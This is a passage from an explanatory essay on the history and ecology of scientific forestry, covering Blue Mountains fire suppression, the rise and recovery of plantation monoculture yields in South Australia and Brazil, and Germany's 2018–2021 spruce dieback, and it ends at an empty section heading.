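Fernow ran the federal government's small forestry division from 1886 to 1898. He thought the principles behind European silviculture were "applicable everywhere", even if American foresters might not want Europe's administrative methods. He then headed a new forestry college at Cornell University and tested these principles on land in the Adirondack Mountains of New York. His crews clear-felled broadleaf forest, sold the wood to a barrel maker and planted conifers. This was the closest American copy of the conversion Scott describes. It failed within a few years because wealthy owners of nearby holiday estates objected and the governor vetoed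 the college's funding in 1903.

Carl Schenck, a forester from Darmstadt, came to the Vanderbilt family's Biltmore estate in North Carolina in 1895 and opened a forestry school there in 1898. He taught logging, road-building and sawmilling as well as how to grow trees, because he thought American owners would practise forestry only if it paid.

Gifford Pinchot, who had managed the Biltmore woods before Schenck, succeeded Fernow in Washington and led the Forest Service from its creation in 1905. He trained at Nancy, in France, and also sought advice from Schlich and Brandis while in Europe. Scott mentions the training but not the Indian connection. Barton (2000), in *Empire Forestry and American Environmentalism*, argues that British India was a model for the huge forest reserves in the United States. Like India, the United States had enormous public forests that nobody had surveyed, so reserving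 and mapping them was more urgent than planting spruce in rows.

### Turning old pine into a normal forest

In March 1906 President Theodore Roosevelt set aside about 2.6 million acres as a forest reserve in the Blue Mountains, dry ranges in northeastern Oregon and southeastern Washington. Its purposes were to protect farmers' water, reduce conflict between stockmen and prevent the waste of timber and pasture, according to *News Article, Forest Reserve Created at Last* (Allen, 2005). The environmental historian Nancy Langston traced what followed in *Forest Dreams, Forest Nightmares* (1995).

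Much of the lower forest consisted of large, widely spaced ponderosa pines. An old stand loses about as much wood to death and decay as it gains from growth, so a forester who wants high net growth will see it as a waste of good land. According to Oregon History Project's *National Forest Timber for Sale*, many forest scientists called such stands "decadent and overmature" and wanted to replace them with younger, faster-growing "regulated" forests, the American name for the normal forest. The foresters also had public-spirited reasons. Baker City Herald's *A tragic tale* (2011), a review of Langston's book, explains that they wanted a permanent timber supply instead of logging by companies that stripped the land and left.

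Converting an old forest brings in a lot of wood that the owner can sell only once. Suppose a forester has 60 hectares of old pine, each holding 300 cubic metres, and fells one hectare a year. For sixty years he sells 300 cubic metres a year. He then returns to the first hectare, where the new stand is 60 years old and holds perhaps 150. The yearly cut halves, although he has followed the plan exactly. (These numbers are invented.)

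The foresters in the Blue Mountains expected such a drop. Langston writes that they authorized very rapid harvests "well knowing" that these would bring down the local timber industry by the 1990s. Across eastern Oregon and Washington, the yearly harvest of ponderosa pine rose from about 400 million board feet to almost 1.5 billion in the fifteen years up to 1929. Harvests in the Blue Mountains did fall sharply in the 1990s, partly because of the earlier overcutting. But the foresters had not expected the new forest to be largely fir.

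### How the pine became fir

1. Before 1900, light fires often burned through the grass under the pines. Old ponderosas have thick bark and survived, but most seedlings died. A traveller in 1853, quoted by Wickman (1992), in *Forest Health in the Blue Mountains*, found the country burned "so often there is not the least underbrush".
2. Livestock ate the grass that carried these fires, and from 1906 the Forest Service put out fires wherever it could.
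3. Seedlings now survived. Young ponderosa needs plenty of light, but grand fir and Douglas fir can grow in shade, so they filled the space under the old pines.
4. Loggers took the valuable pines and left the firs to take over.
5. The firs were crowded and short of water on dry land that had suited pine. Two insects that eat fir needles, the Douglas-fir tussock moth and the western spruce budworm, began a series of outbreaks in 1947.
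6. Dead trees and dense undergrowth gave later fires far more fuel, and flames could climb through the smaller trees into the crowns.

The foresters knew about fire but misjudged its effects. Some timber owners in the West wanted to burn the undergrowth lightly and regularly to prevent bigger fires. *Eastside Forest Management Practices* (Oliver, Irwin and Knapp, 1994) reports that many in the Forest Service dismissed this as a folk practice. Opponents said that even light fires destroyed humus and young trees. That was true, but in these forests killing most of the young trees kept the stand open. In 1935 the agency ordered crews to control every fire by 10 a.m. the next day.

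About 6 percent of the Blue Mountains' national forest burned between 1945 and 1986. At that rate, a given acre would burn about once in 640 years. Oliver and colleagues caution that firefighting was only part of the reason so little burned, because grazing and earlier large fires had also reduced the fuel.

Clear-felling accounted for only about 6 percent of the acreage cut between 1921 and 1992 in the areas that Oliver and colleagues sampled in the Grande Ronde basin. Before 1946, loggers cut every recorded acre by selection, roughly the method that critics of monoculture recommended in Germany. In the Grande Ronde, however, selection removed the species that foresters wanted to keep.

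Wickman puts the cost of spraying against the moth and the budworm since 1948 at well over $50 million. Congress had provided $25,000 for the first beetle campaign in 1910–11, and inflation accounts for only a small part of the difference. Powell's *Important Blue Mountains Insects and Diseases*, a Forest Service paper last revised in 2017, reports that a single budworm outbreak stripped needles from trees across millions of acres from 1980 to 1992. Even where new pine had replaced old pine, the stands became overcrowded and bark beetles killed many trees in the 1970s.

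Foresters were not to blame for all of it. Wickman attributes the great beetle outbreak of the early 1900s, when the Forest Service had barely started work, to drought and old, crowded lodgepole pine. He notes that forests also had serious outbreaks before settlers came. *Significant Mortality of Old Trees Across a Dry Forest Landscape, Oregon* followed 1,617 trees in unlogged, roadless parts of the Blue Mountains and found that a quarter of those at least 300 years old died within ten years. The study attributes the deaths to drought, insects and competition from other trees, so ending the logging would not have been enough to save the old pines.

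The case supports Scott's broader argument better than the German one does, because the foresters failed to get even the timber they wanted. In a passage quoted on World Forest History's *Forest Dreams* (2011), a course blog, Langston says that their "vision of an ideal forest got in the way." But the case does not support a general rule that mixed forests are healthy and pure ones are fragile. The old lower forest was close to a pure stand of pine and needed frequent fire more than a mixture of trees, and the sickly stands that replaced it often contained several species.

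The Forest Service approved limited burning in 1943 and changed its general policy in 1978, but by then fuel had been building up for decades. Wickman thought turning the fir stands back into pine and larch might take a hundred years.

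## Why do many plantation monocultures keep producing?

Many single-species plantations outside Central Europe have produced as much wood in later crops as in the first, and some now produce more. Their managers fertilize poor soils, replant with faster-growing trees, and fell after 7 to 50 years instead of 80 to 120. Most also grow a species from another continent, far from the insects and diseases that attack it in its native range. These plantations show that monocultures don't always decline, but they have drawbacks that timber figures don't measure.

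### The decline that South Australia reversed

South Australia has little land wet enough for commercial forestry, and most of the timber it grows is radiata pine, a Californian species. Foresters began planting it in the state's southeast in the early 1900s, mostly on poor sandy soil where they had cleared eucalypt woodland by hand. They used unimproved seed, weeded by hand and added a little phosphorus and zinc.

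Foresters started replanting the radiata pine plantations in the mid-1930s. Inventories in the 1950s found the second crop growing more slowly than the first, and in 1966 the forester A. Keeves published evidence of the decline. FAO's *Productivity changes and sustainability of radiata pine plantation forests*, which summarizes a 2010 study by O'Hehir and Nambiar, reports that about 85 percent of the plantations lost 25 to 65 percent of their volume, or 3 to 8 cubic metres per hectare a year. The largest percentage losses must come from poor land, because a loss of 8 cubic metres equals 65 percent only where the first crop grew about 12. Where the first crop grew 20, the largest loss was 40 percent.

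That is still worse than the decline Plochmann described in Germany, and it affected most of the state's pine. Early trials failed to correct it, and foresters feared for the future of the timber industry.

The main cause was what foresters did between the two crops. They removed the logs, burned the large amount of slash left behind (branches, needles and thin tops), often after pushing it into long rows, and ploughed the ground. An intense burn could remove 570 to 930 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. Rain brought in only 1.5 to 2 kilograms a year, so it would have needed roughly 300 to 600 years to replace the loss on its own.

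Harvesting logs removes much less nitrogen than burning can. FAO reports that pines on a pumice soil in New Zealand put about 7.5 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare into their trunks each year, or about 220 kilograms over 29 years. One burn in South Australia could therefore remove as much nitrogen as the logs from three or four such crops.

The South Australian case supports part of Scott's explanation. He blamed German foresters for clearing away dead wood, and in South Australia the loss of such material caused most of the damage. But he also blamed growing a single species, and South Australian foresters restored their yields while still growing only pine.

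In the early 1970s, trials of thorough weeding and a nitrogen-rich fertilizer gave good results, and in 1976 the foresters adopted this treatment for all second plantings despite its high cost. Treated stands soon outgrew the first crop on the same sites. From the 1980s, as they planted the third crop, the foresters also stopped burning the slash and left it on the ground, where it kept nutrients and moisture in the sand. They planted seedlings from breeding programmes.

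The third crop has grown 60 to 230 percent faster than the second and 4 to 30 percent faster than the first. Much of the gain over the second crop only made up for that crop's slower growth. For example, if the first crop grew 20 cubic metres a year and the second 13, a third crop that grew 60 percent faster than the second would reach 20.8, only 4 percent more than the first.

Faster growth than in the first crop doesn't show that pine has left the soil as good as it was. FAO credits breeding with raising radiata pine's growth by 1 to 1.3 percent a year, so better seedlings alone could explain the gain, even if the soil were somewhat poorer.

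The recovery also shows again that site classes are an unreliable measure of the land. Foresters judged the class from the trees, so better management could raise the class of the same sand. In the 1960s, they put about 75 percent of new South Australian plantations in the low classes, with 18 to 22 cubic metres a year, and only 5 percent in the high ones, with 26 to 33. From the 1990s, the high classes made up 80 percent of the area.

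### Australian yields today

The Green Triangle, which covers southeastern South Australia and neighbouring parts of Victoria, now has Australia's fastest-growing softwood plantations. Their growth in 2024 averaged 24 cubic metres per hectare a year, according to the trade news site Wood Central. *Plantation Productivity 2025 Analysis* (2025), a summary by the industry research body FWPA, reports that softwoods in almost every region grew at least as fast in 2024 as in 2011. *An analysis of Plantation Productivity*, by the Australian government's agricultural economics bureau, ABARES, finds that softwood growth has been steady or moderately increased over 15 years.

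These averages come from a survey of 20 growers and four industry bodies, and changes in the planted area could have affected them. ABARES's *Australian plantation statistics update 2024-25* reports 1.71 million hectares of plantations nationally, down from 2.01 million in 2009–10. South Australia's area shrank from 188,300 hectares to 162,900. If owners gave up their worst land first, the average would rise even if no stand grew faster. But this could not explain the third crop's gains in South Australia, because O'Hehir and Nambiar compared successive crops.

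### Eucalyptus in Brazil

Brazil's eucalyptus plantations produce more wood per hectare than South Australia's pines. The country's statistics office, IBGE, counted 9.9 million hectares of planted forest in 2024, including 7.7 million of eucalyptus. In July 2026, the president of the Brazilian Tree Industry Association (Ibá) put the total at 10.5 million (Sinpacel, 2026). Eucalyptus is native mainly to Australia. Brazilian companies plant cloned trees and usually fell them after six or seven years.

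CNA (2025), Brazil's farm lobby, puts average eucalyptus growth at 35 to 40 cubic metres per hectare a year. The latest industry figure, Ibá's average for 2024, is slightly lower at 34.4, according to Fastmarkets' *Brazilian forestry industry intensifies investment in genetics, R&D, AI to address climate risks*. Growth had risen for two years in a row but was still 12 percent below the 2021 average of 38.9.

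Part of the drop may come from companies expanding onto poorer land, mostly worn-out pasture, but this can't explain all of it. Sinpacel reports an expansion of 234,000 hectares in 2024. Three years at that pace would add about 700,000 hectares, or 9 percent of the eucalyptus area. Even if the trees on that land had not grown at all, the average would have fallen only to about 35, so trees on the older land must also have grown more slowly. Heat and drought are the most likely causes, but a national average can't separate their effects from those of pests or of clones that no longer suit the climate.

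Growers also often let a second crop sprout from the stumps, which saves the cost of planting. These crops often yield less than the first, so the high average depends partly on replanting with new clones. A 12 percent drop is far from a collapse, but it shows that even the most intensively managed monocultures can lose a good deal of growth within a few years.

### Usutu and British spruce

At Usutu, in Eswatini (formerly Swaziland), companies grew Mexican pine for pulp on rotations of about 15 to 17 years. Evans measured the same plots through successive crops, making Usutu one of the few places where researchers have compared several rotations directly. Nobody fertilized the plots between crops, yet the second crop grew about as well as the first. On most of the forest, the third crop grew better than the second despite a severe drought.

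Usutu is therefore stronger evidence than South Australia that a pine monoculture doesn't necessarily exhaust its soil quickly. But on about an eighth of the forest, where the rock releases little phosphorus, growth fell from one crop to the next, and foresters needed phosphate fertilizer to correct the decline.

A long record of good growth on sample plots doesn't show that a business that depends on the trees will survive. Fires in 2007 and 2008 burned much of the forest, and in 2010 the owner closed the pulp mill.

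Britain has more than 600,000 hectares of Sitka spruce, mostly on upland where the state began planting conifers after the First World War. A typical stand adds around 14 cubic metres of wood per hectare a year over a rotation of 35 to 50 years. Evans reported good second crops there, but the record is still short because many of them are not yet old enough to fell and third crops have hardly begun.

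### What takes the place of a mixed forest?

Planting trees outside their native range leaves their pests behind, which may be the largest advantage and costs growers almost nothing. In California, a natural stand of radiata pine grew about 10 cubic metres per hectare a year over 50 years. Plantations elsewhere typically grow 12 to 34. Stands planted in New Zealand in 1925, long before modern breeding, averaged 23 over 35 years. FAO credits the escape from pests with a gain of more than 75 percent, although it also attributes part of the difference to better growing conditions and locally adapted seed.

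Sitka spruce suffers badly from a weevil in parts of its North American range, but that weevil does not live in Britain. Norway spruce planted in Germany had no such advantage, because the tree and its bark beetles are both native to Central Europe. Using British yields to defend German spruce therefore ignores a major difference in the pests the trees face.

Breeding can also raise yields as much as mixing species does. A gain of 1 to 1.3 percent a year would increase radiata pine's growth by 28 to 38 percent over 25 years, compared with the 25.5 percent gain that Feng and colleagues found for mixing. So a grower who replants with better pines can match the typical gain from mixing and still harvest uniform logs. But growers could also do both, so breeding explains how monocultures can match the yields of mixtures without showing that monocultures are the best choice.

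Fertilizer and slash, the branches and needles left after felling, replace some of what a varied forest would return to the soil. FAO estimates that on the New Zealand pumice soil, harvesting whole trees removes about 15 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year, while harvesting only the trunks removes 7.5. Rain and other sources add 4 to 5. Over 29 years, the net loss is about 90 kilograms per hectare if foresters take only the trunks, or roughly 2 percent of the nitrogen on the site, and about 300 kilograms, or 8 percent, if they take whole trees. Over several crops, removing the slash would therefore turn a small loss into a serious one.

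Short rotations help because they leave less time for something to go wrong. If a stand has a 1 in 200 chance of being destroyed each year, as in the earlier example, about 97 percent of seven-year crops would reach felling, compared with 86 percent of 30-year crops and 67 percent of 80-year crops. Short rotations also let growers replace a failing clone or change how they prepare the soil within a few years.

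But a short rotation helps only if someone measures the growth. South Australia's foresters found the decline because they kept inventories, and they ran trials until they understood it. FAO calls the episode a success for adaptive management, in which foresters monitor results and change their methods in response. Scott similarly advises planners to take small steps and look at the result of each. His critique is therefore compatible with a well-run monoculture, although he would probably object that such a plantation leaves little room for anything besides timber.

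### What the yields cost

One objection to all of these cases is that managers are paying for what the ecosystem used to supply for free. FWPA's *Analysis of long term productivity and productive capacity of a radiata pine* (2014), a long-term study on infertile soils, supports this. It reports that the second crop grew 5 to 8 percent less than the first where foresters added little fertilizer, and over 30 percent more where they added a lot of phosphate.

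The loss without fertilizer was small, so the objection does not show that these plantations would collapse without it. But their high yields depend on fertilizer, and phosphate comes from finite deposits. FAO expects shrinking supplies and rising prices to limit the use of nitrogen and phosphorus fertilizer.

Breeding for growth may have drawbacks that breeders would miss if they looked only at volume. In New Zealand, it may have worsened the wood near the centre of the trunk and made magnesium deficiency more common. Breeding may also have left trees with fewer resources for defending themselves against insects.

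Pests also follow their hosts. The European Sirex wasp lays its eggs in pines and injects a fungus that helps kill the trees. In the New Zealand stands from 1925, it killed trees aged 23 to 28. It reached mainland Australia in the 1960s, and between 1987 and 1989 it killed more than five million pines worth roughly 10 to 12 million Australian dollars in the Green Triangle.

At the New Zealand planting density, five million trees would cover about 3,300 hectares, so the outbreak destroyed only a small share of the region's pine. The wasp mainly attacked crowded, unthinned stands. Foresters controlled it by thinning and by releasing a tiny worm that makes the female wasps infertile. The plantations survived only because people noticed the outbreak and had a remedy that researchers had spent years developing.

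It is less clear whether growing a single species makes such outbreaks worse. Radiata pine often forms almost pure stands in the wild, and the disease pitch canker has infected these stands even where oaks grow among the pines. FAO cites a review which found that mixed forests may have fewer insect problems, depending on the species. FAO still considers pests and diseases, along with climate change, perhaps the greatest threat to radiata pine plantations.

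Water is a more immediate problem in South Australia. Since 2004, the state has regulated water use by new plantations in the southeast, and owners who convert land to plantation need a water licence, although farm forestry is exempt. Raison, Smethurst and colleagues (2012), in *Assessment of Code of Practice for Plantation Forestry*, report concerns from the state environment department that falling groundwater was harming wetlands outside the plantations, especially in very dry years. They note that farmers also irrigate with the groundwater, so nobody knew how much of the damage was due to the trees. Pine seedlings were also invading native forest, made worse by cockatoos carrying the seed.

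The state's Environment Protection Authority, two local government bodies and a catchment management authority nevertheless told Raison and colleagues that plantation forestry had caused no major environmental degradation. The team did not fully evaluate this claim in the field, and it included Nambiar, whose study had documented the recovery in growth.

In response to concerns about wildlife, the industry group FWPA cites research showing that pine plantations provide food and nesting places for some birds, small mammals and invertebrates. In Brazil, companies mix plantations with conservation areas, which Ibá (2024) puts at 6.91 million hectares. These areas could protect far more species than adding a second tree species to a eucalyptus stand would. But the figure is the industry's own, and preserved native forest is a benefit of the plantations only if it would otherwise have been lost.

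High growth need not mean that a plantation stores more carbon, either. *Eucalyptus plantations* (2026), from the French tropical agriculture research centre CIRAD, describes 14 years of measurements from a tower above a Brazilian plantation. Productivity was at a record level, but the researchers concluded that such plantations are not necessarily a carbon sink. Companies remove most of the wood every six or seven years, so fast growth may leave little extra carbon on the land.

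The records are also short. South Australia has grown about three crops of pine, and Britain is mostly on its second of spruce. Brazil has had time for more, but its growers keep changing the clones, and better trees could hide a loss of soil fertility. Damage can take several crops to appear. In a trial of Tasmanian blue gum, a eucalyptus, in southwestern Australia, researchers repeatedly removed the debris left after felling. On the more fertile site, this made no difference to the second crop but slowed the growth of the third.

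## What did the spruce dieback of 2018–2021 show?

Between 2018 and 2021, drought and bark beetles killed spruce over large parts of central Germany. During the *Waldsterben* alarm of the 1980s, crowns had thinned but tree deaths had not risen, whereas this time whole hillsides turned brown and crews cleared them. The dieback is the strongest evidence against the foresters who spread spruce across Germany, because much of it stood on land that was too warm and dry for it. It is weaker evidence against monoculture in general, because pine, which also grows in large pure stands, mostly survived, and ash, which usually grows among other trees, lost a larger share of its area than spruce did.

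### How much forest died

The damage began in 2018, when the storms Friederike and Burglind felled about 16 million cubic metres of timber, according to FVA (2023), the forest research institute of Baden-Württemberg. The drought that followed, from 2018 to 2020, was Central Europe's worst in 250 years measured by soil moisture, according to research cited in *Forest canopy cover loss dynamics in Germany between 2017 and 2024* by Thonfeld, Kacic and colleagues.

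Estimates of the lost area differ because people counted different things. In *A First Assessment of Canopy Cover Loss in Germany's Forests*, Thonfeld, Gessner and colleagues (2022) compared monthly satellite images with the forest of 2017, looking for ten-metre squares that had changed from living trees to dead ones or bare ground. By April 2021 about 501,000 hectares, or 4.9 percent of the forest, had lost their canopy. That figure includes losses from fire, storms and ordinary felling, which the team did not try to separate from beetle damage.

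The agriculture ministry's figure of 277,000 hectares for the end of 2020 (BMEL, 2021) includes only land that needed reforesting. The satellite figure also includes land where enough young trees already stood under the dead spruces.

The worst losses were in a belt of low mountains across the middle of the country. By April 2021 the Harz district had lost 19,620 hectares of conifers, more than any other district, and the Hochsauerland, in the Sauerland hills, had lost 12,462. The later satellite study puts the national total at 924,000 hectares by September 2024, or 8.4 percent of the forest. By then the Harz district had lost 61 percent of its conifers, and Soest, on the edge of the Sauerland, had lost 63 percent. In Thuringia the losses started later and lasted longer. Sonneberg, a heavily wooded district on the Bavarian border, lost 45 percent of all its forest.

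### Timber and money

In August 2020 the government told Germany's parliament that it expected about 178 million cubic metres of damaged timber for 2018 to 2020 (Deutscher Bundestag, 2020). The ministry later revised this to 171 million, well over two years of normal harvest. The amount of insect-damaged wood felled rose from 6 million cubic metres in 2017 to 11 million in 2018 and 32 million in 2019, according to official figures in Junge Welt's *Statistik-Bundesamt* (2020). In 2020, damaged wood of all kinds made up three quarters of everything felled in Germany. It came to 60.1 million cubic metres, the most since the series began in 1990, according to *Weniger Schadholz aufgrund von Waldschäden*, a release from the federal statistical office, Destatis.

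Owners could not wait for a better price, because dead spruce soon loses value and beetles breed in it. *Rückgänge im Wirtschaftsbereich Forstwirtschaft* ("Declines in the forestry sector") reports that the output of German forestry fell from 5,155 million euros in 2019 to 3,961 million in 2020, and that the sector made a net loss for the first time since 2003. Over the same period, felling rose from about 68 million cubic metres to about 80 million, so the value of output per cubic metre fell by about a third, from 76 euros to 49. This is only a rough guide to log prices, because the accounts cover more than log sales, and the pandemic also hurt business.

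A price fall of that size cuts profit by a much larger share than income. In the earlier invented example, an owner sells a 60-year-old stand for 20,000 euros per hectare and makes a profit of 8,217 euros after subtracting the planting cost with interest. If the price drops by a third, he sells the same wood for 13,333 euros and his profit falls to 1,550 euros.

### What the inventory of 2022 found

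Field crews measure sample plots across Germany about every ten years for the national forest inventory. The fourth inventory, with 2022 as its reference year, is the best single record of the dieback's effects. The Thünen-Institut, the federal research institute that runs the inventory, reports in *Der Wald in Deutschland* ("The Forest in Germany") that spruce lost 461,000 hectares, or 17 percent of its area, between 2012 and 2022, compared with 242,000 hectares in the previous decade. Pine replaced spruce as Germany's most common tree.

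The volume of standing spruce fell by 16 percent. The stock of all species together fell by about 6 percent from 2017, or 220 million cubic metres, to 3.7 billion. This was roughly the 2012 level, so the dieback wiped out the gain made between 2012 and 2017. The forest also grew 16 percent less wood per year than in the previous inventory period. The institute attributes this to the loss of fast-growing spruce, the ageing of the remaining trees and the long drought.

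Trees store carbon as they grow and release it when they rot or burn. Between 2017 and 2022, the carbon stock of German forests shrank by 41.5 million tonnes, equal to about 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 30 million a year. For the first time in decades, the forests released more carbon than they took up. New wood products stored a net 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, offsetting only a small part of the loss.

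Pretzsch's example suggested that pure spruce on good land would keep its lead over a mixture with beech unless about a fifth of the spruce was destroyed before anyone could sell it. Loggers removed 86 percent of the damaged wood of all species, so the dieback probably destroyed too little timber to erase that lead for the country as a whole. It did far more harm to the foresters' other goal under Hartig's rule, a constant supply of wood. Owners had to sell more than two years' harvest of damaged wood in three years, and much of it came from middle-aged stands that were still growing fast.

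The greater loss may be in future harvests. The normal forest depended on each crop growing like the last, but replanting pure spruce would now be reckless on much of the cleared land in the Harz and the Sauerland. Long after selling the dead trees, owners there will still be without the high yield that justified planting spruce.

### How bark beetles kill a forest

The spruce bark beetle, *Ips typographus*, is about five millimetres long and breeds under the bark of spruce. In most years it attacks only weak or recently dead trees. When a beetle bores into a healthy spruce, resin flows into the hole and can trap the insect or push it out.

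1. Severe drought leaves the tree with too little water to keep up this defence. Trees that a storm has just thrown down can hardly defend themselves at all, so the fallen timber of early 2018 gave the beetles a place to multiply.
2. The first males to get through the bark release a scent that attracts more beetles. If enough arrive together, they use up the tree's resin faster than the tree can replace it.
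3. The females lay their eggs under the bark. The larvae eat the layer that carries sugar down to the roots, and the spruce nearly always dies.
4. The young beetles fly out and look for another spruce.

Warmth speeds up every stage from egg to adult, so a long, hot summer leaves time for another generation. From 2018 to 2020, the FVA observed a third generation in Baden-Württemberg, even in the low mountain ranges. The extra generation matters because the population multiplies each time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 beetles survive the winter, each generation is ten times as large as the last, and killing a healthy spruce takes 2,000 beetles. The second generation then has 10,000 beetles, enough to kill five healthy trees, and the third has 100,000, enough to kill fifty. Once there are that many, the beetles no longer depend on weak trees.

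The way foresters had planted the spruce made this easier. In a pure stand, the nearest tree is always another spruce, and in an even-aged one the trees become attractive to the beetle at about the same time, because it prefers older trees with bark thick enough to breed in. The many stands that foresters planted in the 1950s and 1960s were around 50 to 70 years old when the drought began, so the beetles found large connected areas of suitable trees.

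Foresters tried to stop the outbreak by felling infested trees and removing the logs before the young beetles flew out. Satellite images show that two thirds of the canopy loss occurred between November and April, when winter storms strike and crews prefer to work. Thonfeld and colleagues note in their first study that researchers increasingly doubt whether this felling works. It can slow a small outbreak, but in a large one crews also cut many surrounding trees as a precaution, which adds to the cleared area.

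### Was this a distribution shift?

Distribution shift occurs when a system must work in conditions that differ from those it was tuned for. The term comes from machine learning, but the idea applies to any rule based on past records. German foresters based their rules about which species to plant on which land mainly on how trees had grown in the eighteenth, nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when the climate was cooler.

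Several features of the dieback fit the warning about optimizing a simplified model. Yield tables assume an unchanging site, so foresters could not use them to work out what a warmer summer would do. Spruce is naturally a mountain tree in most of Germany, and Thonfeld and colleagues write that most of the country's spruce forests now lie outside the range of conditions that suits the species. In cool, wet mountains, spruce could tolerate some warming, but lower down it could tolerate little or none.

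From September 2017 to September 2024, Saxony-Anhalt lost 67 percent of its spruce forest, Brandenburg 49 percent and North Rhine-Westphalia 47 percent. Bavaria, which has far more spruce and reaches up into the Alps, lost 7 percent. North Rhine-Westphalia lost more hectares of spruce than Bavaria, 114,000 against 97,000, although it started with less than a fifth as much.

Calling this a shift can excuse the foresters too much, because they caused part of it themselves by planting a mountain tree at lower altitudes. They also had warnings that it was doing poorly there. Wiedemann had studied stagnating spruce at these altitudes in the 1920s, and a beetle outbreak had followed the drought of the late 1940s.

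A severe drought can also occur in a stable climate. Suppose the old climate produced a drought like that of 2018–2020 once every 250 years. A forester in 1850 who felled his stands after 80 years should then have expected about 27 percent of them to go through such a drought, even if he had no reason to expect warming. To that extent, the dieback was a rare event that the plans did not account for.

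One drought is not enough to tell how much of the damage was due to bad luck and how much to warming. The case for a real shift rests on the beetles' extra generation and the expectation that hot droughts will become more common. The term "shift" fits best in places like the middle slopes of the Harz, where spruce had grown well for generations, and fits badly in the dry lowlands, where planting spruce was risky from the start.

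### What the models had forecast

Forest scientists had expected spruce to suffer from warming. Pretzsch's 2005 simulation, in which spruce grew more slowly in warmer, drier summers, got the direction right. But a growth model mainly calculates how much wood living trees add in given weather, so the losses it predicts are typically gradual. In a beetle outbreak, a spruce stand may lose very little while its trees can still defend themselves, and then lose everything in two summers.

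Economic models did include the risk of tree death, but they usually estimated it from past storms and outbreaks. In the invented example earlier in this account, one stand in 200 is destroyed each year. Saxony-Anhalt's loss of 67 percent in seven years is about 15 percent a year, thirty times that risk. Some of the loss was ordinary felling, but even half that rate would be far more than an owner would have planned for.

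### Was monoculture to blame?

Thonfeld and colleagues compared the losses in Germany's 608 forest growth districts with more than 40 features of each district, such as rainfall, temperature, altitude and tree species. The share of spruce in the forest best predicted the loss. They connect this with the weakness of even-aged spruce stands, but note that a statistical relationship does not prove a cause. Their model explained about 39 percent of the differences in loss between districts, partly because it did not include the storms and droughts themselves.

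This result supports blaming spruce, but it does not show whether growing spruce in monoculture made the losses worse. Suppose beetles killed 40 percent of the spruces in both pure and mixed stands. A district whose forest was 80 percent spruce would lose 32 percent of its forest, and one with 20 percent spruce would lose 8 percent. The share of spruce would predict the loss perfectly, even though growing spruce in pure stands made no difference.

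Spruce covers about half of Bavaria's forest and only a tiny part of Brandenburg's, yet Brandenburg's spruces were more than six times as likely to disappear, probably because Brandenburg is warmer and much drier. If concentration mattered, each spruce should have been more likely to die where there was more spruce around it, which is the opposite of this pattern. But the states' climates differ so much that these figures can't be used to judge the effect of mixing. Experiments provide better evidence. In one in Bavaria, spruces under drought did better with beech neighbours. This suggests that mixing would have saved some spruces, but not that it would have saved spruce as a crop on hot, dry land.

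The inventory allows a broader comparison of species.

| Species | Area in 2022 (ha) | Change since 2012 (ha) | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine | 2,396,000 | −41,000 | −2 |
| Spruce | 2,297,000 | −461,000 | −17 |
| Beech | 1,819,000 | +130,000 | +8 |
| Oak | 1,265,000 | +119,000 | +11 |
| Douglas fir | 261,000 | +47,000 | +22 |
| Silver fir | 211,000 | +28,000 | +15 |
| Ash | 201,000 | −56,000 | −22 |

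Pine lost 2 percent of its area, even though its main range is the northeastern lowland, one of the driest parts of Germany, and much of it grows in uniform plantations very like the forest in Scott's book. In Saxony-Anhalt in 2020, older pines had clearly fuller crowns than spruce, beech or oak, according to NW-FVA's *Waldzustandsbericht* (2020), a report from the forest research institute for northwestern Germany. But pine may yet do worse, because the institute that runs the inventory reports that drought, insects and fungi are affecting it.

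Ash, by contrast, grows mostly as a scattered tree in mixed woods, yet it lost 22 percent of its area to a fungus that spread into Central Europe around the turn of the century. Growing among other species did not protect the ash, but it did protect the forest, because neighbouring trees can fill the gap when an ash dies, whereas the death of a pure spruce stand leaves a clearing.

The areas in the table also reflect planting and conversion, so the changes do not measure how many trees died. Beech gained area while many beeches were in poor health. idw's *Wald im Trockenstress* (2020) reported that crown condition had worsened in every species in 2019. The institute now describes clear drought damage in beech that was not yet visible when its crews took their measurements. In Saxony, 37 percent of beeches were clearly damaged in 2024 and 30 percent in 2025, according to Medienservice Sachsen,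 the state government's press service.

Still, no district lost more than 7.4 percent of its broadleaf forest by September 2024, while several lost over half their conifers. Satellites miss single dead trees, the usual form of damage in beech, so the true gap is smaller, but counting those trees is unlikely to eliminate it. The drought harmed nearly every species, and beetles then killed large numbers of the weakened spruce.

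Protected forests died as well. In the Harz National Park, rangers leave most dead trees standing, so satellite images show grey slopes there instead of clearings. Much of the park's spruce was planted long before the park existed, and its lower slopes are former plantations, so the deaths there don't prove that forestry was not to blame, as some people claim. The deaths on the highest ground are better evidence for that view, because spruce grows naturally there and beetles killed it too. Natural spruce forests are often nearly pure and fairly even in age, because few other trees can stand the cold, and they had beetle outbreaks before people planted spruce. The Ore Mountains, which have some of the largest surviving spruce forests, had modest losses at first, but their losses rose in the two years up to September 2024.

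### Have the forests recovered?

The dying has slowed, but the surviving trees are not healthy. In its 2020 crown survey, the federal agriculture ministry (BMEL) found clear thinning in 44 percent of spruces, up from 36 percent a year earlier. Although 2023 and 2024 were wet, the Thünen Institute's *Für die Erholung der Bäume reicht der Regen nicht mehr aus* (2025) ("The rain is no longer enough for the trees to recover") reports no improvement in the forest's condition. The ministry's own headline for the 2025 survey was that the forest had stabilized, but Uhlmann's article *Man sieht den Wald ohne Bäume nicht* (2026), in the left-wing daily junge Welt, reports that the survey found full crowns on only 21 percent of all trees, compared with about 40 percent when the surveys began in the 1980s.

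Fewer trees are dying, but the survivors are recovering slowly. In Saxony-Anhalt, the yearly death rate was 1.8 percent in 2020, according to NW-FVA. *WZE-Ergebnisse für alle Baumarten für Sachsen-Anhalt* (Klinck and Paar, 2025) reports that it had dropped to 0.42 percent by 2025. Part of the improvement is because beetles killed the most exposed spruces first, and the remaining ones stand in cooler or wetter places. In Hesse, *WZE-Ergebnisse für alle Baumarten für Hessen* (Paar and Klinck, 2025) reports that 9 percent of trees were severely damaged or dead, the same share as a year earlier.

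The beetles are still a problem. In 2023, crews felled 38.7 million cubic metres of damaged wood, more than half of the whole harvest, and insects were still the main cause of the damage. Klinck and Paar report that a dry spell from March to June 2025 again stressed some forests in Saxony-Anhalt. Thonfeld and colleagues expect the next large losses in the Ore Mountains, Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg, where most of the remaining spruce grows.

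### What should replace the spruce?

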